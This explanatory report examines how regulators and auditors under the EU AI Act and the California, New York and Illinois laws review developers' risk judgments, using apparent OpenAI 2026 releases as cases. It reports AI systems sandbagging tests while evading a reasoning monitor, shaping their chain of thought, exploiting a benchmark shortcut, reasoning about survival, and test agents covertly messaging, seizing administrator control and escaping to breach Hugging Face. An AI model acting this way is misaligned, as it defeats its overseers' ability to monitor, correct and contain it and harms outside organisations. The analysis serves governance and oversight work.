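# How judgment calls under principles-based AI regulation are audited after the fact

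## What counts as a judgment call and what an audit of one can test

Principles-based regulation sets a goal or standard and lets the regulated firm decide how to meet it. Most laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) largely take this approach. They require developers to manage severe risks but leave them to work out what that takes in each case. Such a decision is a judgment call when the rules require the developer to make it but do not determine the answer, and the evidence is uncertain. Months later, a regulator, auditor, court or panel of experts (the "reviewer") may have to decide whether the developer judged well. This is hard because a good or bad outcome may be due to luck rather than the quality of the developer's reasoning.

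### Rules and principles

A speed limit is a textbook example of a rule. Drivers know in advance that they may not exceed 70 miles per hour, and a camera can establish a breach. If the law instead required a reasonable speed, it would be a principle, and a court would have to consider the rain and the traffic. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to introduce the choice that faces AI legislators. An AI law might set a principle, such as that frontier systems be safe and secure, or a rule, such as that developers test each system for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release, with no protocol named, lies between the two. A reviewer can establish whether any testing took place without weighing reasons, but whether the developer ran the right tests is open to argument. The paper therefore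 treats rules and principles as the ends of a spectrum and places each requirement on it separately instead of labeling a whole law.

Legislators fix a rule's content when they draft it, whereas a principle gets its content only when a firm interprets it and acts. The regulator therefore has to decide case by case whether the firm's conduct was consistent with the principle. That costs more, gives firms less certainty and leaves room for arbitrary enforcement. But rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, go out of date, and tempt firms to satisfy only the letter, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

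For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles. Legislators should mandate high-level principles and write specific rules only where they already can, for instance on the categories of information that developers must report. Regulators and outside parties should closely monitor how developers comply, which requires investigative powers and perhaps a safety case for each new system (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). Governments should meanwhile build up the expertise to judge what they see. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in the developers' offices, and they expect requirements to become more rule-like as good practice emerges.

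Seven assumptions support this advice. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are immature. Developers are best placed to improve those practices because they have the researchers, money and full access to the models, but their incentives diverge from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, yet they are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules for it. Developers, who are few and rich, can tolerate legal uncertainty.

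Schuett and colleagues' advice depends most heavily on regulators being able to assess practices they could not have specified. If regulators cannot do this, closely overseeing compliance with principles amounts to trusting the developer. Schuett and colleagues consider assessment significantly easier than specification and expect regulators to consult independent experts when they lack the knowledge themselves. This is plausible, but it is in tension with the assumption that regulators know little. They also concede that developers' incentives could support either approach, because a company that would bend a principle to its own advantage might game a rule just as readily. They would accept a more rule-heavy regime if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could specify them, if others could innovate about as well as the developers, and if legal certainty were a main aim.

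### The judgment calls in one release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 shows where such decisions arise. Like other large developers, OpenAI publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders makes recommendations, and top management decides. These decisions also matter legally, since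 OpenAI (2026) describes in a separate document how its practices align with Californian and European requirements.

OpenAI had to choose which risks to consider. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company put less understood dangers into separate "Research Categories". One of these is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, make that placement debatable. When testers told Astra to fail questions on dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures. The monitor caught nearly all of those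 by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

OpenAI also chose the tests itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not detail the capability tests. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and added three new ones. Some trial versions of the model had found a shortcut in one of the retired tests, where a variable name containing "single_true" revealed that only one of the five candidate answers was correct. OpenAI set provisional pass marks for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting them was difficult. Astra stayed below the Critical mark on all four current tests. It came closest on a task about packaging variants of a viral shell,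 scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.600 that was based on expert guidance.

OpenAI took about a month to decide whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On August 7, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. On August 18, it reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the model might qualify, and by the release it had decided that the model did. One way for a model to qualify is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The evidence that Astra could do this was strong but mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of a widely used browser that lacked some production protections, and 12 more hours to defeat the official release. Irregular, an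 outside security lab, saw Astra exploit unknown flaws in browsers and phones but did not see it successfully attack a fully hardened target. A reviewer could read "many" and "hardened" more strictly than OpenAI did. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical outside commentary, accepted the Critical rating. It was more critical of OpenAI's finding that Astra was below High in self-improvement, because the results gave readers little idea of where that threshold lay.

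The next judgment was mitigation adequacy, or whether the safeguards reduced the risk to the level that the framework accepts. The framework's word is "sufficiently", with no number attached. OpenAI's management found the safeguards sufficient based on an internal report, which the system card summarizes publicly. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found some jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added countermeasures. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the biological requests that it ought to refuse. OpenAI argues that someone building a weapon would need tailored help at many steps, so one leaked answer matters less than persistent probing, which refusals, blocks and bans are meant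 to stop. The case that 82.9% is adequate depends on this account of how an attacker works.

OpenAI had to decide whether to accept the remaining risk of releasing Astra. The model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, had become a poorer guide to what it was doing. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra could shape that text as instructed 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing alignment tests in which it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company said it would not accept further losses of this kind beyond a limit without new ways to show that good behavior carries over to new situations. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that a model able to recognize tests and hide its reasoning may do well on such tests whatever its tendencies.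 This weakens OpenAI's evidence but does not show that the risk was unacceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that better science alone would not settle the matter, because people also disagree about what counts as harmful and what makes an evaluation good.

### Refusals as successes

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it harder to measure what the model can do. If the model declines to explain how to fix a failed virus culture, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have given the right answer. For the High biological threshold, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skill and reported two scores for each. For the higher score, it counted every refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

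| Test | Indicative threshold | Original score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The scoring changes the verdict only on the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about things people learn from colleagues or at the bench. The two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so 16 questions moved from failure to success. Astra needed 48 to reach the threshold, so the verdict depends on whether it could have answered at least 10 of those 16 correctly. Blind guessing among four options would get about 4.

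OpenAI could also have left refused questions out of the score, as SecureBio does in its own scores. That would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, if the 16 were all the refusals. Leaving them out assumes that the model knows as much about the questions it refuses as about the ones it answers, which may well be false. For the Critical tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse. That removes most of the ambiguity, although the altered model may perform differently for other reasons. On one protein task it scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40.

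As long as the ambiguity remains, the developer has to choose which error to risk. Counting refusals as failures may cause it to miss a dangerous ability, while counting them as successes may credit the model with an ability it lacks, leading the developer to pay for needless safeguards and turn away biologists with legitimate work. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, *M* the harm from missing this and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). A developer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore act once *p* passes 10%, and one who thinks they are equally bad should wait until it passes 50%. Better tests can improve the estimate of *p*, but the developer still has to judge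 how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible and, to some extent, disclosed, but objects that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical step. Outsiders can hardly contest a value judgment they do not recognize as one. The stakes were modest here, since Astra passed three of the four thresholds with the adjusted scores and would have passed two without them, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. The cautious method also makes the scores less informative. Astra refused more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to this rather than to greater ability.

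### Four tests of the same decision

Suppose a reviewer examines the refusal scoring and the release a year later. An adherence review would check whether OpenAI did what its own framework says, for example whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards before the release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) calls this a compliance review and separates it from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and its application are good enough to control the risk. Where a framework uses words like "sufficiently", adherence requires little more than that management found the safeguards sufficient, which the reviewer can confirm. The framework can also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems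 of the AI company Hugging Face. The reviewer would have to establish which version was in force at the time.

In a process review, auditors would ask whether OpenAI reached its decision carefully, given what it could know at the time. They would check whether anyone considered leaving the refusals out or running the helpful-only version on the tacit-knowledge questions too, and whether staff wrote down their reasons before they saw the scores.

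In a re-performance, the reviewer answers the developer's question independently and compares the two answers. Here, the reviewer could put the 16 disputed questions to a helpful-only Astra and count the correct replies. The standard of review, set by the law in question, determines how wrong OpenAI would have to be for the reviewer to find a breach.

In a results review, the reviewer examines what happened after a decision. For a single release, this means checking whether anyone used the model to cause serious harm. Over many decisions, the reviewer can also check whether the developer's forecasts were calibrated, for example whether events it rated 10% likely happened about one time in ten.

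These reviews can reach different conclusions even if no reviewer makes a mistake. If the helpful-only model got only 3 of the 16 questions right, a re-performance would put Astra below the threshold on that test. A process reviewer might still approve of OpenAI's scoring, because the company had a good reason to prefer overestimating. A results review would probably reveal nothing, since either strong safeguards or a harmless model could explain a year without incidents. The sharpest conflict is between the quality of a decision and its outcome. In the table, a good decision is one that was sound given the evidence available at the time.

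| | No serious harm follows | Serious harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Earned success: process review and results review both approve | Bad luck: process review approves, results review of the single case condemns |
| **Bad decision** | Good luck: process review condemns, results review of the single case approves | Earned failure: process review and results review both condemn |

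A developer could pass or fail an adherence review in any of the four cells, because it can faithfully follow a poor framework or depart from a good one. A re-performance will usually reach the same conclusion as the process review if the reviewer uses only the evidence available at the time, but the two can differ where that evidence supported more than one answer.

A single outcome can reveal little about the judgment behind it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm and a careless one a 20% chance, and that developers make 100 of each. Harm follows 2 careful releases and 20 careless ones. A reviewer who sees harm and infers carelessness will be right 20 times out of 22, but will wrongly blame two developers who judged well. A reviewer who sees no harm learns almost nothing, because 80 of the 178 harmless releases were careless. Even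 a developer who made five careless releases would have about a one-in-three chance of causing no serious harm.

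## What AI laws ask a reviewer to decide

A real reviewer of the Astra release could not choose freely among these tests, because the law determines which decisions the reviewer may question, what the developer must hand over and how wrong a judgment must be to count as a breach. EU officials may examine whether a developer has reduced the risk enough. Officials in California, New York and Illinois mostly check whether the developer published a safety framework, followed it and described its risks honestly.

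### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier models. Under Article 55, they must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including those that stem from a model's development. The article does not specify how far they must reduce these risks. They must also evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", so a reviewer has to know which methods were the best available at the time.

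The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission's guidance on its enforcement powers. A signatory adopts a safety framework to ensure that the systemic risks from its models "are acceptable" by criteria it sets itself. It must describe and justify those criteria, which include a series of risk tiers, and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. Under Commitment 4, it then decides whether a model's risks are acceptable and, on that basis, whether to proceed.

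Because providers must justify their criteria, a reviewer can test their reasons. Suppose a provider accepts any biological risk short of a model designing a new pathogen unaided. The reviewer can ask why the provider drew the line there, and whether its reasons still hold for a model that helps novices grow a known virus. The Code requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", though it gives no figure to compare the answer with. A provider with much looser criteria than its competitors would need to explain why, but this comparison is less useful if every provider is lax.

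Signatories must also assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. They assess whether they followed the framework separately from whether it is adequate, so a company that faithfully follows a poor framework should pass the first part and fail the second. The Code says that adherence to its terms is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory kept every commitment and still breached Article 55.

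The Code provides material for a results review. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached, and they may express the estimate as a probability distribution. A reviewer could later compare these estimates with what happened, although the measure does not require this.

The Commission, acting largely through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91, it may request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model and its source code. These powers make re-performance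 possible, since experts could, for instance, put the disputed biology questions to Astra and reach their own conclusion.

Article 93, on remedies, lets the Commission request measures to comply with the more general duties in Articles 53 and 54, but this clause does not mention Article 55. To request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission needs an Article 92 evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Disagreeing with the provider's written reasoning is not enough. Oddly, the harsher remedies of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model carry no such condition, only the general requirement that any request be "necessary and appropriate".

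Article 101 sets a different standard for fines. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". Suppose Astra's safeguards proved too weak for a reason that no competent tester could have found in September 2026. After an evaluation, the Commission could request stronger safeguards without proving fault, but it would struggle to justify a fine. To find negligence, it would have to conduct a process review, asking what a careful provider would have done with the evidence available. It can also fine a provider for supplying misleading information, without ruling on the underlying judgment.

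These articles leave open how far the Commission should defer to a provider whose criteria are defensible but laxer than the Commission would like. A strict official could assume there is a right answer about what is "acceptable" and check whether the provider reached it, while a lenient one could check only whether the provider's answer was reasonable.

### The first EU inquiries and the research exemption

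The first inquiries concern incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked other organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

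The companies may have a defense that the Act does not cover the incidents, which would end the matter before anyone examines their judgment. Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A recital, one of the explanatory passages in the Act's preamble, extends this exemption to work on commercial products as well as pure science. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to them.

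Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The text gives this view some support, since Article 55 covers risks from development and under Recital 114 providers should evaluate models "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A complete exemption for everything before release would be hard to reconcile with either provision. Article 2 also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase is a poor description of an accidental escape, since nobody set out to test the agents on other companies' systems.

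One way to reconcile these provisions is to let the Commission ask, once a model is on the market, whether its provider had properly assessed the risks beforehand, including those from development. This reading would not cover a model that is never released, unless using it inside the company counts as putting it into service. A broad exemption would exclude many important judgment calls from review, such as whether to run a dangerous test and how securely to isolate the model.

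### California and New York

In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including setting capability thresholds, applying mitigations and reviewing their adequacy before deployment. SB 53 does not require the thresholds to be sensible or the mitigations to be adequate. Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but they did not make due care a duty.

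*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the reasoning behind this design. Developers hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave society exposed.

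This is a reasonable argument for not fixing a safety level yet, but SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Employees who work on these risks may report dangers to the attorney general without retaliation. But the bill requires no audit and gives neither office a model-testing power like Article 92's. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess.

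Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or transmit a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited statement or not following its own framework. By comparison, a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold could face an EU fine of €15 million.

A Californian court comes closest to judging the quality of a decision when it applies the ban on false statements. Developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is, in short, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".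 A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill.

Both conditions must hold. A developer who sincerely believed an absurd safety claim gets no protection, and neither does one who made a plausible claim while privately believing it false. Suppose a serious attack showed that OpenAI had been wrong to call Astra's safeguards sufficient. If the statement was materially false or misleading, a court would have to consider whether OpenAI believed it and had reasonable grounds at the time. The court would in effect be conducting a process review of the decision, although the alleged violation would be the statement rather than the release.

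The exception does not cover breaches of the framework. If a developer reasonably but wrongly concludes that its framework does not require a test, the exception may protect its public statement that it complied, but skipping the test is still a violation. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to break.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with almost the same duties and the same good-faith exception. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

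The remaining differences give New York's reviewers slightly more to check a framework against. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, so reviewers could reject one for vagueness alone. An office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and may adopt regulations to implement it, including further reporting requirements. Such regulations could make frameworks easier to check, but the Act does not expressly authorize the office to decide how safe a model must be.

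Both states also set deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A deadline is a bright-line rule, meaning that a reviewer can establish a breach without weighing reasons. But deciding when the reporting period began may take judgment. In New York, it can begin once the developer knows enough for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and careful people could disagree about when the evidence shows that.

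### What an Illinois auditor must decide

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual outside audit to the Californian model. It became law in July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements.

Law firms disagree about which requirements an audit under the Illinois Act checks. Skadden's memo *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describe an audit of the Act's obligations in general. But Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes a check against the developer's own framework.

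The text calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, and repeats that wording in its list of what the audit report must contain. This wording supports neither reading. Section 10 covers the framework, but also the reports that developers publish with each new model, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on false statements. The audit does not extend to incident reporting, the disclosure statements that developers file with the state or whistleblower protection, which have their own sections.

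The best argument for the wider reading comes from Section 17, which lets developers comply by following equivalent federal rules. To qualify, the federal rules must require audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting that are at least equivalent to what Illinois requires, so the drafters may have thought their own audit covered incident reporting. But Section 17 only determines which federal rules qualify, which makes it a weak basis for overriding Section 10's wording. The drafters also wrote "this Act" elsewhere in the audit provision, which suggests they chose "this Section" deliberately. Auditors will still see some incident handling, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

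The Act does not define "substantially complied". In ordinary legal usage, the phrase allows for minor departures that leave a requirement's purpose intact. If a framework requires a safeguards review before each release, an auditor might excuse minutes filed a week late but not a review held after the release. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

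The framework's wording determines how far the auditor must judge the safeguards themselves. If the framework lets management decide whether safeguards are sufficient, as OpenAI's does, the auditor may need only to check that management approved them. If the developer promises in its framework not to release a model without sufficient safeguards, the auditor could read this as a promise about the safeguards themselves and would then have to assess them. The Act does not specify whether the promise should be read this way.

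Because the ban on false statements is part of Section 10, the auditor also has to consider whether the developer's public claims about risk were materially misleading and, if so, whether the good-faith exception protects them. An auditor who only checked whether staff had followed the framework's procedures would miss these questions of substance.

The Act does not make the auditor's conclusion binding on the Illinois attorney general, who alone can seek penalties. Penalties apply to any failure to comply with the framework, not only a substantial one, so a developer could pass its audit and still owe a penalty for a smaller lapse. The amount depends on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if it fails to commission an audit, but not merely because the audit is unfavorable.

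### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for all AI. They signed it with the president on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

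A reviewer can easily check whether a company met the December deadline. It is less clear what the auditors should examine, since companies must hire them a month before the standards are due. Standards for internal controls could support a process review, for example by requiring companies to record dissent before a release, but they could also lead to little more than a check that the right committees exist. Because the accord is voluntary, a company would not break the law simply by failing its audit.

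### Following a weak framework faithfully

Suppose a developer sets its threshold for biological risk so high that only a model able to create a new pathogen without human help would reach it. The developer's framework covers all ten matters, and the developer follows it fully. Under SB 53, the attorney general could not penalize the developer just for choosing a poor threshold. The developer would risk a penalty mainly if it made a misleading claim, for example that a model below the threshold posed no serious danger. New York could demand more detail and Illinois would send an auditor, but neither state requires a stricter threshold.

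In the EU, the same developer would have to justify the threshold, and the Commission could reject the justification or have experts test the model. A provider that had not signed the Code would still have to mitigate its systemic risks under Article 55. This protection depends on the Commission being able and willing to judge adequacy.

The states also make it easier than the Code does for developers to weaken a framework when it suits them. Developers have 30 days to publish a material change and their justification, so the public might not learn of a looser framework until after a model's release. The Code requires signatories to confirm their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

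The table shows which tests each regime covers. For the three states, it includes only the powers in their AI laws, not any general investigative powers an attorney general may have.

| Regime | Adherence review | Process review | Re-performance | Results review | Can a developer comply by following a weak framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for signatories of the Code | Yes, through the justification of criteria and the negligence test for fines | Yes, under Article 92 | Limited: incidents can prompt a new assessment, but no duty to score forecasts | No, if the Commission enforces adequacy |
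| California | Yes, by the attorney general | Mainly for public statements | No express power | Limited to incident reports | Yes, if its statements are not misleading |
| New York, from 2027 | Yes, by the attorney general | Mainly for public statements | No express power | Limited to incident reports | Yes, if it also gives enough detail |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Yes, by an auditor and the attorney general | For public statements and internal controls | Not expressly required, but a firm promise in the framework could lead to it | Limited to incident reports, outside the audit | Yes, if its statements are not misleading |
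| White House accord | Depends on the standards due in January 2027 | Possible, through standards for internal controls | No known requirement | No known requirement | Possibly, depending on the standards |

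## OpenAI's disputed risk judgments of 2026

OpenAI made three contested decisions in 2026 that show what a reviewer would face. In February, it decided that a new coding model did not need safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. In June, its staff let a test continue after a security alert, and two weeks later OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the summer, OpenAI had to decide whether its models had reached Critical, the highest level of danger in its safety framework.

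### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In one, where a model must attack simulated networks from start to finish, it solved 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was High.

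OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. Without them, a model that hacks well might get around the company's own controls. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on such safeguards. It argued that it did not need to meet that standard because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

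The framework's text only weakly supports OpenAI's reading. It lists the capability, risk and safeguards for each threshold in separate columns. For High cybersecurity, the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, but the safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI can argue that safeguards are pointless where the risk they address cannot arise. But the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made the argument in a safeguards report, where its Safety Advisory Group could examine it, instead of using it as a reason to skip the report. In the system card, OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and promised to make the condition explicit in later versions.

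Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for this. It relied on proxy tests, such as TerminalBench, and on the judgment of internal experts. Other results in the system card were mixed:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work.
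- OpenAI interpreted the network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from the security lab Irregular.
- In other tests by Irregular, the model sometimes stopped early, often because it gave up or asked for hints against instructions, and the testers had to make it continue.

OpenAI assumed the model had dangerous hacking abilities because it could not rule them out, but it relied on a lack of evidence when judging autonomy, even though its tests were weak. A reviewer should ask why OpenAI was not equally cautious about both. OpenAI might answer that its monitoring suggested the model had a low tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low rates of covert deception, but it saw the model sometimes deliberately underperform on tests and reason about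 "optimizing for survival".

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The group also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the model had completed its full testing and governance process. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

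An adherence review would therefore have to start by establishing what the framework means. If reviewers accept a developer's explanation of an unclear commitment, offered after a complaint, the developer will rarely be in breach. Records from before the release would help show how OpenAI understood its framework. If the Safety Advisory Group discussed the autonomy condition in January, OpenAI probably understood the framework to include it. If the condition first appeared in a draft of the system card, a reviewer would have more reason to suspect that the company adopted a convenient reading late.

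### Which OpenAI document SB 53 enforces

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework that it publishes under the law. OpenAI has two frameworks, and for current models it has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI describes the other, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A breach of the Preparedness Framework is therefore no longer automatically a breach of SB 53.

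It is less clear which document had this status in February, when SB 53 had been in force since January but the Frontier Governance Framework was not yet public. The Midas Project assumed that the law covered the Preparedness Framework, and in the reply Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant, not whether it was binding. If OpenAI had published no other framework for SB 53 by then, the Preparedness Framework was the natural candidate, because otherwise the company would have had none. A reviewer would need to confirm that it had this status before considering the Midas Project's complaint.

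The change matters because OpenAI promises less in the newer document. The document repeats the High and Critical definitions for cybersecurity as Tiers 2 and 3, but its table does not require misalignment safeguards at Tier 2 or a halt to development at Tier 3. OpenAI instead commits to deploying a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. It calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". The attorney general would find it harder to bring a complaint like the Midas Project's about a model released today, unless OpenAI had made a misleading statement about its safeguards.

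### The alert of June 27

In June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to AI agents in the test that were using a shared software service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

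The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The right-hand column shows what the company's staff had noticed at each point, which a process review would have to rely on.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
| June 26 | Took administrator control of the shared service | Responders found evidence of this on July 5 |
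| June 27 | Scanned the research network | On-call staff investigated and let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders shut it down, added restrictions and resumed cyber tests |
| July 8–13 | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the breach |
| July 19–21 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI detected the activity, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed the breach |

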